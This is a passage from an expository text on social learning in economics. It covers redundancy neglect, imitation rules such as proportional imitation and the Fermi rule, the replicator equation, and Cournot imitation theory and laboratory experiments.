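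Eyster and Rabin illustrate the damage with doctors who see which drugs their colleagues prescribe but not how the patients fare. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%, so each recovery doubles the odds that a drug is good and each failure multiplies them by 8/9. A doctor who has had one success with a drug should therefore give it up if her next six patients fail to recover. Suppose a later doctor knows that one doctor took up the drug and that 31 others then followed. She should still drop it after six failures of her own, because the followers' choices reflect only the first doctor's success. A naive doctor assumes that each of the 32 has seen a recovery, and it would take 189 failures to outweigh that many recoveries.

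The example is meant to help explain why doctors prescribed mercury for syphilis for some 400 years. The mercury case is weak evidence, since Eyster and Rabin concede that even now it is hard to prove that mercury did more harm than good.

### Moving against some of the choices one sees

A rational person sometimes has to subtract a signal to avoid counting it twice. Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation. Given what everyone else did, the person becomes less confident in an option the more strongly someone earlier favoured it.

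Suppose a restaurant critic publicly puts the odds that the Anchor is better than the Bell at 5 to 1. Two local residents read the review, combine it with what they know themselves, and separately put the odds at 2 to 1. A tourist sees all three opinions. Everyone favours the Anchor, but the residents' odds are lower than the critic's, so each resident must have had evidence against it. The tourist should add the two residents' log odds and subtract the critic's, because the sum counts the critic's opinion twice. In odds, this is 2 × 2 / 5 = 4/5, so the Bell is slightly more likely to be the better restaurant. If the critic had given lower odds and the residents had still said 2 to 1, the tourist should have thought better of the Anchor.

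The effect can be larger in a bigger group. Suppose three people each say, on separate evidence, that they are 60% sure of the Anchor. Three more people see those opinions, add their own evidence, and also say 60%. The first three opinions together imply odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Each of the second three must therefore have private evidence that favours the Bell by 9 to 4. All six signals together give the Anchor odds of 8 to 27, or 23%, so a rational observer should be fairly confident in the Bell even though all six people lean towards the Anchor.

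Most research on cascades uses a single line in which everyone sees everyone ahead of them. When people in such a line reveal their full beliefs, each person needs only the most recent belief and has nothing to subtract. Eyster and Rabin show that this arrangement is unusual. Suppose two people have watched the same earlier person but not each other, and a later person watches all three. If people can work out all the relevant evidence behind what they see, somebody must anti-imitate. This pattern of observation occurs whenever several people act at once, as when farmers plant each spring after seeing last year's fields.

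The calculation assumes that everyone else has reasoned correctly. If the two residents never read the review, their opinions do not reflect the critic's, and a tourist who subtracts the critic's opinion from theirs discards good evidence.

### An experiment with sums

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people account for redundancy when the task involves only adding and subtracting. The 168 participants were students at University College London. Each received a signal, the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips, and then estimated the sum of that signal and the signals of everyone who had gone before them. They saw all the earlier estimates but not the signals behind them. Participants earned £24 for an exact answer and lost 25p for each unit of error.

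Half of the participants moved one at a time, and the rational rule for them was to add their own signal to the latest estimate. The other half moved four at a time and saw every estimate from earlier periods. In the second period, they only had to add the four first-period estimates to their own signal. By the third period, each of the four second-period estimates included all the first-period signals, so adding those estimates would count each first-period signal four times. The rational rule was then to add up the second-period estimates, subtract three times the sum of the first-period estimates, and add one's own signal.

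| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that followed the rational rule, after the opening periods | 75% | 16% |
| Wrong estimates that erred in the direction of overcounting | 72% | 78% |
| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
| What participants would have earned from their own signals alone | £16.99 | £18.32 |

Participants who moved one at a time gained from seeing others' estimates, though less than they could have. One person's error stayed in the running total, and most later participants added to the latest estimate as if it were correct. As a result, only 17% of the later estimates matched the true total. The average participant would have earned £18.51, slightly more than they did, if they had scaled down what they inferred from others by 31%.

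Participants who moved four at a time would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's estimates. They averaged £8.90 in the last three periods, but would have averaged £16.60 by relying on their own signals. There was some anti-imitation, with 35% of third-period estimates following the rational rule exactly. This fell to about 10% in later periods, where the rule is much more complicated.

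One game shows how the errors grew. The first-period signals, which everyone entered correctly, were −8, −10, −6 and 6. In the third period, two participants added their own signals to all eight earlier estimates and entered −98 and −96, when the correct answers were −18 and −16. By the sixth period the correct answers lay between −30 and −2, but three of the four participants entered −1,654, −1,732 and −2,046. The participant who entered −2,046 followed the rational rule exactly, but was further from the correct answer than anyone else in the game because that rule multiplies the oldest estimates by as much as 81 and so magnifies other people's mistakes.

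However, participants were much less naive than in the extreme model. A first-period signal should count once in every later estimate. On average, it counted about 3 times in the third period and 20 times in the sixth. With complete naivety, it would have counted 5 and 625 times. Even this moderate overcounting made other people's estimates more harmful than helpful.

These results may overstate how long the mistake persists. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy until the end, yet by the third game of a session, those who moved four at a time followed the rational rule more often than they simply added everything up. How the results carry over to restaurants or doctors is less clear. Eyster and colleagues suggest that people may notice redundancy more readily in real opinions than in numbers, or that they may miss redundancy elsewhere that is easier to see in bare sums.

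### Correlated news and repeated averaging

People can make the same mistake when they read reports instead of watching choices. Suppose a news agency estimates the size of a demonstration at 100 thousand. Three newspapers have their own estimates of 50, 40 and 30 thousand, but each averages its estimate with the agency's, so they print 75, 70 and 65 thousand. If all four original estimates are equally reliable, the best guess is their average, 55 thousand. A reader who averages the agency's figure and the three printed ones gets 77.5 thousand, because the agency's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The reader could recover each newspaper's own estimate by doubling the printed figure and subtracting 100 thousand.

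In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann used experiments to test how people handle signals that draw on a common source. Eyster and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that participants tended to ignore the overlap and so counted the source twice. Participants did not have to work out how other people think, so a failure to imagine others' reasoning cannot be the only cause of redundancy neglect.

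Averaging is also the basis of a well-known model of how opinions spread through a network. In the model of DeGroot (1974), each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' latest opinions. If *x*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s opinion in round *t* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives it, then

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where each person's weights add up to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe such updating as mechanical, because the weights do not depend on where the neighbours got their opinions.

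Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl estimate how many people the Bell can seat. Ben talks to both Ana and Carl, who don't talk to each other. Ana and Carl start at 20 and Ben at 90, and in each round everyone averages their own estimate with those they hear. After one round, Ana and Carl are at 55 and Ben is at 43.3. After two, Ana and Carl are at 49.2 and Ben is at 51.1, and all three eventually settle on 50. If their first guesses were equally good, the best estimate was the plain average, 43.3. Ben had that figure after one round, and the others should then have copied it from him. Instead, Ben treated Ana's and Carl's new estimates as fresh evidence, although his own first guess had half the weight in each. In the final estimate, his first guess has a weight of 3/7 and theirs 2/7 each, because he talks to more people.

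DeGroot's rule and naive inference both count the same information more than once. Under DeGroot's rule, people average opinions, so the group's opinion stays within the range of their first guesses, though well-connected people have too much influence on it. People using naive inference add up evidence instead, so their confidence can grow without limit.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri tested DeGroot's averaging rule against Bayesian updating among villagers in India and students in Mexico. Participants first received private signals about which of two states was true, then guessed repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. Eyster and colleagues report that, in a 2017 version of the study, a model in which everyone used an adapted DeGroot rule fitted the data better than any mixture of DeGroot and rational participants.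 The published version found more Bayesian reasoning among the students than among the villagers, so one should not assume that everyone follows the averaging rule.

### When redundant choices help

So far, other people's choices have done harm when they repeated information that someone had already counted. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) found that such choices can also help. Their experiment had 606 participants in six treatments. In the main comparison, groups of eight tried to work out whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In each of 20 rounds, each participant guessed and then saw a ball that matched the urn's majority colour 60% of the time. Participants earned $20 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct and $5 if it was wrong.

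All 234 participants in this comparison could see a table of every ball drawn for every member of their group during the game. For 82 of them, this was the only information. The other 152 also saw what everyone had guessed. The guesses added no information about the urn, so perfect reasoners would have done equally well with or without them. Anyone who counted the guesses as extra evidence should have done worse.

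Participants who saw others' guesses were right 5.1 percentage points more often on average, a difference significant only at the 10% level (standard error 2.8 points). When the numbers of red and green balls differed by no more than 14, participants chose the more frequent colour 73% of the time without others' guesses and 79% of the time with them. They relied heavily on the guesses in these close cases and almost ignored them when the balls clearly favoured one colour.

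The guesses added no new evidence about the urn because everyone had read the same table of 80 balls, but they could still help a participant who had misread the table. If seven people are each right 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right about 91% of the time. Real groups gain less, partly because people who copy each other also share mistakes.

Agranov and colleagues capture this in a model in which each participant picks one other member at random and looks at that person's last guess. The probability of guessing red is

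P(red) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β*S* + γ*A*)]),

where *A* is +1 if the other person guessed red and −1 if they guessed green. *S* is the number of red balls minus the number of green ones, divided by a power of the total number of balls, because people find the same lead less persuasive in a larger sample. With the parameters estimated for participants who saw both balls and guesses, someone who ignored the guesses would choose red 69% of the time after seeing 45 red balls and 35 green. If everyone also gives the estimated weight to one other person's guess, and the count stays the same, the figure settles at about 74%. Copying helps because the average guess is right more often than not, but it needs people who still look at the balls. If nobody did, the guesses would contain no information to pass on.

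Participants who scored well on a short reasoning test relied on others' guesses in close cases at least as much as low scorers did. Among high scorers, those whose response to others' guesses was above the median were right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for the rest. Among low scorers, the figures were 86% and 70%. Participants chose how much to copy, so these gaps may partly reflect other differences between them, such as how much attention they paid.

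The main comparison has a design weakness. The pandemic closed the laboratory in San Diego, so Agranov and colleagues ran all three sessions without others' guesses online at Ohio State University, but only four of the eight sessions with others' guesses. Those eight sessions produced very similar results online and in the laboratory, so the setting is unlikely to explain the difference, but it can't be ruled out because nobody played the signals-only version in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues also cite Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020), who found that seeing the other person's guesses made no significant difference in groups of two. Errors have little chance to cancel out when there is only one other person to consult.

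Whether mistakes cancel out largely explains why copying helped in the urn game but did harm when people moved four at a time in the adding game. People who misread a close count err in both directions, while people who overcount old signals all err towards those signals, so each new estimate makes the error worse. The urn game also limits the damage one person can do, because a bad guess is only one vote among eight, and eight new balls are shown publicly every round. In the adding game, one participant entered −584 in the fifth period, and anyone in the sixth who added up the earlier estimates included it in full.

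People can learn from others' guesses without seeing the evidence behind them, but they learn less than they would from the evidence itself. In another of Agranov and colleagues' treatments, participants saw their own balls and the others' guesses, but not the others' balls. They were right 7.6 percentage points more often than participants who saw only their own balls, and 7.8 points less often than those who saw everyone's balls but no guesses. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when participants couldn't see each other's balls and had to rely on the guesses. When participants saw both the guesses and everyone's balls, the larger groups were right 6.5 points more often.

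The number of people in the chain also matters. Moving one at a time was profitable in the adding game, but about a fifth of the participants whose rule could be identified did not use the rational one, and their errors stayed in the total. When Eyster and colleagues simulated a game twice as long with the same mix of rules, the last person earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by ignoring everyone else.

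## Rules for copying success and what they lead to in theory

A person who sees only what others chose has to infer whether they chose well. Often people can see the results too. For example, a farmer can look at a neighbour's harvest, and a firm can read a competitor's accounts. People who see results can copy successful choices without working out what anyone else knew.

### The rules

The simplest rule is to imitate the best. Of all the actions a person saw in the last round, including her own, she chooses the one that earned the most. The rule is ambiguous when the same action earned different people different amounts. Suppose a diner had a meal worth 6 at the Anchor. She saw two others eat at the Bell, where one meal was worth 10 and the other nothing, and a third have a meal worth 7 at the Crown. If she judges each restaurant by its highest payoff, she goes to the Bell next time. If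 she judges by the average payoff, she goes to the Crown, because the Bell averages only 5.

When a person sees only one other person, imitating the best means copying the other's action if it earned more than hers and otherwise keeping her own. Economists call this rule "imitate if better".

Under proportional imitation, she is more likely to copy a better-paid action the larger the gap. Let πᵢ be her own payoff, πⱼ the other person's, and *L* and *H* the lowest and highest payoffs possible. Then

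P(copy) = (πⱼ − πᵢ) / (*H* − *L*) if πⱼ > πᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by *H* − *L* keeps the probability between 0 and 1. A larger divisor would also work, but people would then switch more slowly.

The Fermi rule takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics:

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)]).

The rule has the same logit form as the noisy choices in the cascade experiments, and β, like λ there, measures how strongly people respond to a difference in payoff. When β = 0, people copy half the time whatever the other person earned. When β is small, the probability of copying is roughly ½ + β(πⱼ − πᵢ)/4, so it rises almost linearly with the difference. As β grows, the rule approaches imitate if better, except that people still copy half the time when payoffs are equal. The value of β depends on the units of payoff, so if a researcher measures payoffs in cents instead of dollars,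 β must be 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

The table gives the probability that someone who earned 6 copies another person, when payoffs lie between 0 and 10.

| Other person earned | Imitate if better | Proportional imitation | Fermi, β = 0.1 | Fermi, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 100% | 10% | 52% | 88% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
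| 2 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.03% |

People who follow the Fermi rule sometimes copy a person who did worse than they did. Under proportional imitation this never happens.

### Which rule to want

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) asked which rule a person with very little information should want to follow. In his model, everyone in a population repeatedly chooses among the same actions, whose payoffs depend partly on luck. Between choices, each person sees the action and payoff of one other person, and any two people are equally likely to see each other. Nobody remembers earlier rounds or knows how good the actions are on average.

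Schlag considers a newcomer who replaces a randomly chosen member of the population and starts with that member's last action. He calls a rule improving if the expected payoff of a newcomer who follows it never falls from one round to the next, however good the actions are and however many people use each one. Schlag shows that a rule is improving exactly when the population's average payoff is never expected to fall if everyone follows the rule.

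A person who wants to pass this test should switch only to an action she has just seen. That action might be exactly as good as her own, and all the others might be as bad as possible, so trying one of the others could only make her worse off.

The rule "imitate if better" fails the test because of luck. Suppose the Anchor always serves a meal worth 4, while the Bell serves one worth 10 with probability 0.45 and one worth nothing with probability 0.55. The Bell is the better restaurant, with an average of 4.5. One diner from each restaurant compares last night's meals, and whoever had the worse meal switches. The Anchor's diner switches with probability 0.45 and the Bell's with probability 0.55. More people therefore leave the Bell than join it, and in a very large population everyone ends up at the Anchor.

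Under proportional imitation, the Anchor's diner switches with probability 0.45 × 6/10 = 0.27 and the Bell's diner with probability 0.55 × 4/10 = 0.22. The Bell wins less often but by a larger margin, and the size of the margin now affects the chance of switching. The net movement towards the Bell is 0.05, which equals the difference in average payoff, 0.5, divided by 10.

This works for any actions. When two people see each other, only the one who earned less might switch, so the probability of a move from *i* to *j* minus the probability of a move from *j* to *i* is (πⱼ − πᵢ)/(*H* − *L*). This expression is linear, so its average over good and bad luck is proportional to the difference between the two actions' average payoffs, and people move on balance towards the action with the higher average. Schlag proves that, among rules based on copying, only those whose net movement is proportional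 to the payoff difference pass the test.

The Fermi rule therefore fails this condition, because its net movement follows a curve. How badly it fails depends on β. With β = 0.1, the diners in the example still move towards the Bell on balance, but with β = 2, they react almost as strongly to a gap of 4 as to a gap of 6, and they drift to the Anchor. When payoffs are noisy, people can do better by responding less sharply to the payoff gaps they see.

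Other rules besides proportional imitation are also improving. For example, a diner could ignore how much the other person enjoyed their meal and copy them with probability (*H* − πᵢ)/(*H* − *L*), so that she is more likely to copy the less she enjoyed her own. This rule produces the same net movement and the same expected improvement as proportional imitation, and no improving rule does better than these two. Schlag prefers proportional imitation because it is the only one of the best rules under which people never copy someone who did worse. It also involves the least switching and makes the average payoff vary least from round to round.

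His case for proportional imitation depends on these people knowing little. A diner who remembered her last twenty meals could estimate each restaurant's average and would need the rule less. To use the rule, she also has to know the limits *L* and *H*. If payoffs had no upper limit, the only improving rules would be ones that leave the average payoff unchanged, such as never switching. The rule "imitate if better" is safe when luck affects every action in the same way, because the action with the higher average payoff then also gives the higher payoff more often. *Which one should I imitate?* extends the analysis to people who see more than one other person, and the best rule is again a variant of proportional imitation.

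### The replicator equation

In a large population, proportional imitation leads to a simple law for how actions spread. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of people using action *i* and μᵢ its average payoff. If people meet at random, a person using *j* sees a person using *i* with probability *p*ⱼ*p*ᵢ. The net flow from *j* to *i* in one round is therefore

*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ(μᵢ − μⱼ) / (*H* − *L*).

Adding this up over every other action *j* gives the change in the share of action *i*:

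*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) − *p*ᵢ(*t*) = [*p*ᵢ / (*H* − *L*)] Σⱼ *p*ⱼ(μᵢ − μⱼ) = *p*ᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄) / (*H* − *L*).

The last step uses the facts that the shares add up to 1 and that Σⱼ *p*ⱼμⱼ is the population's average payoff, μ̄. The result is a discrete version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In biology, a type spreads because it leaves more offspring than average. Here an action spreads through copying, at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Schlag shows that over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population will very probably stay close to the path given by this equation.

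If half the diners start at each restaurant, the average payoff is 4.25 and the Bell's share rises by 0.5 × 0.25/10, from 50% to 51.25%. The share reaches 99% after about 90 rounds. The equation also implies that an action nobody uses stays unused, however good it is, because people who only copy others cannot discover new actions. The Fermi rule with a small β gives approximately the same equation, with β/2 in place of 1/(*H* − *L*).

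### Copying competitors

Copying the most successful firm in a market can make all the firms poorer because, unlike diners who order the same dish, firms affect each other's profits. Vega-Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied this in a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 30, the price is 30 and each earns 900. If one firm raises its output to 40, the price drops to 20 and its profit falls to 800, but its rivals, still producing 30, earn only 600 each. They see that the firm producing 40 earned the most, so they copy it. When all three produce 40, the price and everyone's profit are zero.

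The firms then stay at 40. If one firm cuts its output to 30, the price rises to 10 and the firm earns 300 instead of nothing, but its two rivals now earn 400 each. The rivals have no reason to copy a firm that earns less than they do, and the firm that cut its output sees them earning more and returns to 40. All three firms producing 40 is the Walrasian outcome, in which price equals marginal cost, here zero.

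All the firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm that sells most earns most. Copying it raises output until there is no profit left. If production were costly and the price fell below cost, the smallest firm would lose least, and copying it would bring output down again. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, write that imitators overlook how more output lowers the price. In the example, the first rival to copy the move to 40 has its profit drop from 600 to 400, and once the last rival follows, all three earn nothing.

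*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the argument beyond selling goods to a wider class of games, including contests in which people spend money to win a prize and the use of a common resource such as a fishery. Fishermen who copy whoever made the most money end up fishing as if their own catch had no effect on the total, even when there are only a few of them.

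### Stochastic stability

The example so far required one firm to move to 40 for no obvious reason. Without such moves, three firms that all produce 20 would do so forever, earning 1,200 each, because none of them would see anything different to copy. The same is true of any other output that all three share. To find out which of these states matter, theorists assume that each firm occasionally makes a mistake or tries something at random.

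A state is stochastically stable if, in the long run, the firms spend a noticeable share of their time in it even when mistakes become extremely rare. This depends on how many mistakes it takes to enter and leave each state. In the example, a single firm that tries 40 can bring the others to 40 from any lower common output, but one mistake is not enough to leave 40. If each firm errs about once in 100 rounds, two given firms err in the same round only about once in 10,000. The gap between these waiting times grows as mistakes become rarer. Vega-Redondo proved that the Walrasian outcome is the only long-run outcome of such a process.

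The theorem depends on the firms being identical. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) shows that any fixed cost advantage, however small, can overturn it. Suppose one of the three firms receives a bonus of 50 each round, whatever it produces. When all three produce 40 and this firm moves to 39, the price is 1 and it earns 39 + 50 = 89, while its rivals earn 40. The rivals don't know about the bonus, so they copy the cut. The firm can lead them down one unit at a time until all produce 23. With steps of a half, it can lead them down to 6.5. As the steps become finer, every common output becomes stochastically stable.

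Such a firm also affects profits well before the very long run. Apesteguia and colleagues simulated three firms for 60 rounds, with each firm choosing at random 10% of the time and otherwise imitating the best. Average profits, not counting the bonus, were 38% higher when one firm had it. The result can also change if firms remember more than the last round. Market experiments are therefore needed to test whether real people behave as the theorem predicts.

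### Whom one compares oneself with

Earlier theories of imitation seemed to contradict each other. In the same Cournot markets, Vega-Redondo's model led to the Walrasian outcome and Schlag's to the Nash equilibrium. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, found that the difference came from the reference group, rather than from the more obvious explanation that one model's firms imitate the best and the other's use proportional imitation. Vega-Redondo's firms watch their own competitors, while Schlag's individuals watch people in the same position as themselves who are playing against someone else.

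Suppose there are several separate markets, each with three firms that produce 30 apiece. One firm raises its output to 40 and earns 800. A firm in another market sees this but does not copy it, because it earned 900 by producing 30. The firm that moved sees the 900 and goes back to 30. The table shows how three moves look from each point of view.

| Move by one firm | It earns | Its rivals earn | Firms in other markets earn |
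|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 30, when all produce 20 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| From 30 to 40, when all produce 30 | 800 | 600 | 900 |
| From 40 to 30, when all produce 40 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

Rivals copy both increases and reject the cut. Firms in other markets copy the first increase, reject the second and copy the cut. These firms copy a move exactly when it raised the mover's own profit, because they still earn what the mover would have earned without it. Comparing their profit with the mover's therefore tests whether the move was worthwhile. A comparison with rivals doesn't test this, because the move also changed what the rivals earned.

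Apesteguia and colleagues proved this for markets with five possible outputs: 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. Nine players, three in each of three roles, form new three-firm markets every round. The proof covers a broad class of rules under which people never switch to an action that scored worse than their own and have some chance of copying the one that scored best. Under all these rules, the only stochastically stable state is everyone producing 40 if players see their competitors, and everyone producing 30 if they see only people in the same role in other markets.

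The exact rule does matter when players see both groups. Suppose all nine produce 40 and one switches to 30, earning 300. Each of the switcher's two competitors then sees four players who produced 40. The two competitors themselves earned 400 each, and the other two, who are elsewhere, earned nothing. An output of 40 therefore loses to 30 if a competitor compares average payoffs, since its average is 200, but wins if the competitor compares highest payoffs. As a result, the stochastically stable outputs are 30 and 36 under the average rule, and 30, 36 and 40 under the highest-payoff rule.

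Whom people compare themselves with usually matters more than how they copy. There are exceptions, because the class excludes rules under which people sometimes copy actions with lower payoffs. One of the two rules that Schlag recommends for people who see two others is such a rule, and Apesteguia and colleagues show that it makes every common output stochastically stable, whomever people watch. The same reasoning applies to the Fermi rule, under which any single mistake has some chance of spreading to everyone. However, the firms need not spend equal time in each stochastically stable state, and with a large β they could spend nearly all of it at one output.

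Players can reach the long-run outcome fairly quickly. Apesteguia and colleagues simulated 60 rounds in which players chose at random 20% of the time and otherwise imitated the best. Output averaged 37.7 when players saw their competitors, 30.3 when they saw their counterparts in other markets, and 33.6 when they saw both. Because of the random choices, the average could hardly have exceeded 38 even if every deliberate choice had been 40. Players who watched their competitors reached the long-run outcome within about ten rounds. Those who watched their counterparts took longer, because they often got stuck for a while in states where each role had settled on a different output.

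### Exploiting an imitator

Firms that copy their rivals can end up with no profit, but their rivals do no better. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) examines whether a clever opponent could take advantage of someone who only imitates. It considers symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same options and payoffs. The imitator copies the opponent's last action if it earned strictly more than the imitator's own, and otherwise repeats its own. The paper favors the opponent by assuming that she knows exactly what the imitator will do, never makes a mistake, and looks ahead forever, aiming only to earn more than the imitator in total.

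In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, they get nothing. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. The opponent can go straight and gain a lead of 3, but the imitator then goes straight in every later round, so the opponent can never extend her lead. An opponent who cared only about her own payoff would do best to keep swerving, and both players would get 3 in every round.

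In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an opponent can beat an imitator every round. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent wins with paper. The imitator then copies paper and loses to scissors, then copies scissors and loses to rock. The opponent's lead grows without limit. Duersch and colleagues call this a money pump.

Their main theorem is that, in games with a finite number of actions, only cycles of this kind allow a money pump. When an opponent gets ahead, the imitator copies the action she used. To get ahead again, the opponent needs an action that beats that one, and so on. Since the number of actions is finite, she can go on forever only if the actions eventually form a cycle. If the game contains no set of actions in which each is beaten by another in the set, her total lead is limited.

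Many games that economists study contain no such circle. In some, the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest difference possible in one round. These include every symmetric game with two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, as well as simple public goods games and Cournot markets with two firms and linear demand and costs. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, prove the same limit for exact potential games, where one function tracks how much any player gains by changing their own action.

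The Cournot case shows where the limit comes from. Take two firms, a price of 120 minus total output, and no costs. If the opponent produces *x* and the imitator *y*, the difference in their profits is

(*x* − *y*)(120 − *x* − *y*) = (120*x* − *x*²) − (120*y* − *y*²).

Each time the opponent gets ahead, her *x* becomes the imitator's next *y*, so when her gains are added up over the rounds, all the terms cancel except the first and last. If the imitator starts at 30, the opponent gains a total lead of 900 whether she goes straight to 60 or goes to 40 first, gaining 500 and then 400. Once both produce 60, the price is zero and she cannot gain any more.

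An imitator can be hard to beat and still earn nothing, even though it would have been better off with a patient partner and a lower output. Its protection against being beaten also depends on small details of the copying rule. Suppose two firms sell the same product, customers buy from the cheaper one, and the imitator copies its opponent even when both earned the same. When both are earning nothing, the opponent can raise her price and wait for the imitator to follow. She can then undercut it repeatedly until the price is back at cost, and repeat the cycle forever.

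Two opponents working together can exploit an imitator even in an ordinary Cournot market. In an example from Duersch and colleagues, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. At first the imitator produces nothing, while the opponents produce 22.5 each and earn 1,012.5 each. The imitator then copies them and produces 22.5, but in the same round one opponent produces 68 and the other produces nothing. The price falls just below cost, so the idle opponent does best, and the imitator copies her and produces nothing. The opponents then share the market again. They repeat this cycle and take turns overproducing, which loses the one who does it only 34 each time. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) identifies a class of games with more than two players in which this cannot happen and imitate if better remains unbeatable.

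All these results concern people who copy their opponents. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, considered someone who copies a person in the same role in another group. For example, an employee who manages a firm's apple juice production copies the colleague in charge of orange juice, but does not want to do worse than him. Ueda proved that copying guarantees she will do no worse only if a person's payoff depends only on their own action. This holds whether she copies every time or only when she is behind.

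The three-firm market shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the employee and her colleague both produce 30, but her two competitors produce 40 each and his two produce 30 each. She earns 300 and he earns 900. She earns less in every round but can't catch up by copying him, because he already produces the same amount. Watching people in other markets can lead a whole population to the more profitable Nash equilibrium, but it does not protect an individual whose competitors produce more.

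Ueda also found that a little experimentation helps. Suppose that whenever the employee falls behind, she has a small chance of picking an action at random instead of copying. She is then almost certain not to do worse than her colleague in the long run, provided that one action always brings the highest payoff in the game, whatever the competitors do. Eventually she either stops falling behind or finds that action, and then she never has a reason to switch. Few markets contain such an action, and Ueda concludes that success from copying a friend is very limited.

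## Copying rivals in laboratory markets

Vega-Redondo's theorem predicts that firms that copy their most profitable rival will expand until nobody makes a profit. It assumes that people look at their rivals' profits, copy the highest earner and keep copying while their own earnings fall. Experimenters test this by having people run the firms in a laboratory Cournot market and paying them in proportion to their profits.

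### Showing firms their rivals' profits

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) compared five versions of a market with four firms. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output is 79.2 units in the Nash equilibrium, 99 in the Walrasian outcome and 49.5 when the firms maximize their joint profit. Each of the 120 participants faced the same three rivals for 40 rounds. In each round, participants had a one-in-three chance of having to keep their previous output, because the theory assumes that firms do not always adjust.

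In two of the versions, participants knew how price and costs worked and had a profit calculator on their screens. They could enter a total output for their rivals and see their own best response.

| What participants knew about the market | What they saw after each round | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs, with a calculator | Rivals' total output, the price and own profit | 82.6 |
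| Demand and costs, with a calculator | The same, plus each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only that price falls as total output rises, and that conditions are constant and the same for all | Each firm's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each firm's output and profit | 138.9 |
| Nothing | Own profit | 93.6 |

The top two rows give the clearest test. A firm's best response depends only on its rivals' total output, which both groups saw, so the extra information should have made no difference. But participants who received it produced 11% more. At these average outputs, the four firms' combined profit would be about 1,360 per round without the information and about 680 with it.

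To find out why, Huck and colleagues estimated how far participants moved from their previous output towards three targets: the best response, the output of the most profitable firm and the average output of their rivals. A weight of 1 means moving all the way. Participants who had both the calculator and the details of each rival put a weight of 0.37 on the best response, 0.34 on the rivals' average and only 0.11 on the most profitable firm. The weight on the most profitable firm varied widely between participants. Six of the 24 moved significantly towards that firm's output, and five of those six did not respond significantly to the other targets. A minority of committed imitators may therefore have made the whole market more competitive. Without the calculator, participants put the most weight, about 0.45, on the most profitable firm.

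High output alone is not evidence of copying. Participants who saw only their own profit could not copy anyone, but they produced more than those who had a calculator and saw everything. Ignorance of the market also explains much of the average output of 138.9, which was far above the Walrasian level and led to losses in almost every round. Participants could produce anything from 0 to 100 units and had no idea where to start. Huck and colleagues suspected that they had not understood the situation, so they added the version with a little market information. Average output in that version was 96.4, close to the Walrasian 99, but this excludes one market in which a participant produced 99 or 100 units in 18 of the last 20 rounds.

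Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, studied three-firm markets under three information treatments, each designed to encourage a different rule. Copying the most successful firm should lead to the competitive outcome. Forming beliefs about rivals and acting on those beliefs should lead to the Nash equilibrium. Following the "exemplary" firm, whose output would bring the highest profits if everybody chose it, should lead to collusion. The results largely matched these predictions. Apesteguia and colleagues summarise the two experiments as showing that participants came close to the Nash equilibrium when they had just enough information to work out a best response, and became more competitive when they also saw how each rival was doing.

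### Watching rivals or counterparts

In these experiments, participants could compare themselves only with their own rivals. The theory of Apesteguia and colleagues predicts that people who instead watch their counterparts in other markets will reach the Nash equilibrium. The researchers tested this prediction in Bonn with 162 participants, using the nine-player design from their proofs.

Participants chose one of five letters in each of 60 rounds. The letters stood for the same five outputs as in the proofs, from 20 to 40, but participants knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and two other people's, and that the rule never changed. So they could not calculate a best response, and they did not know that everyone had the same rule. After each round they saw the choices and payoffs of a reference group, and this group differed between the three conditions. The table compares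 their behaviour with the earlier simulation of players who mostly imitated the best.

| Reference group | Average output | Average output of simulated players | Choices that fitted imitate the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparts in other markets | 30.3 | 30.3 | 48% |
| Both | 31.7 | 33.6 | 55% |
| Own rivals | 33.0 | 37.7 | 59% |

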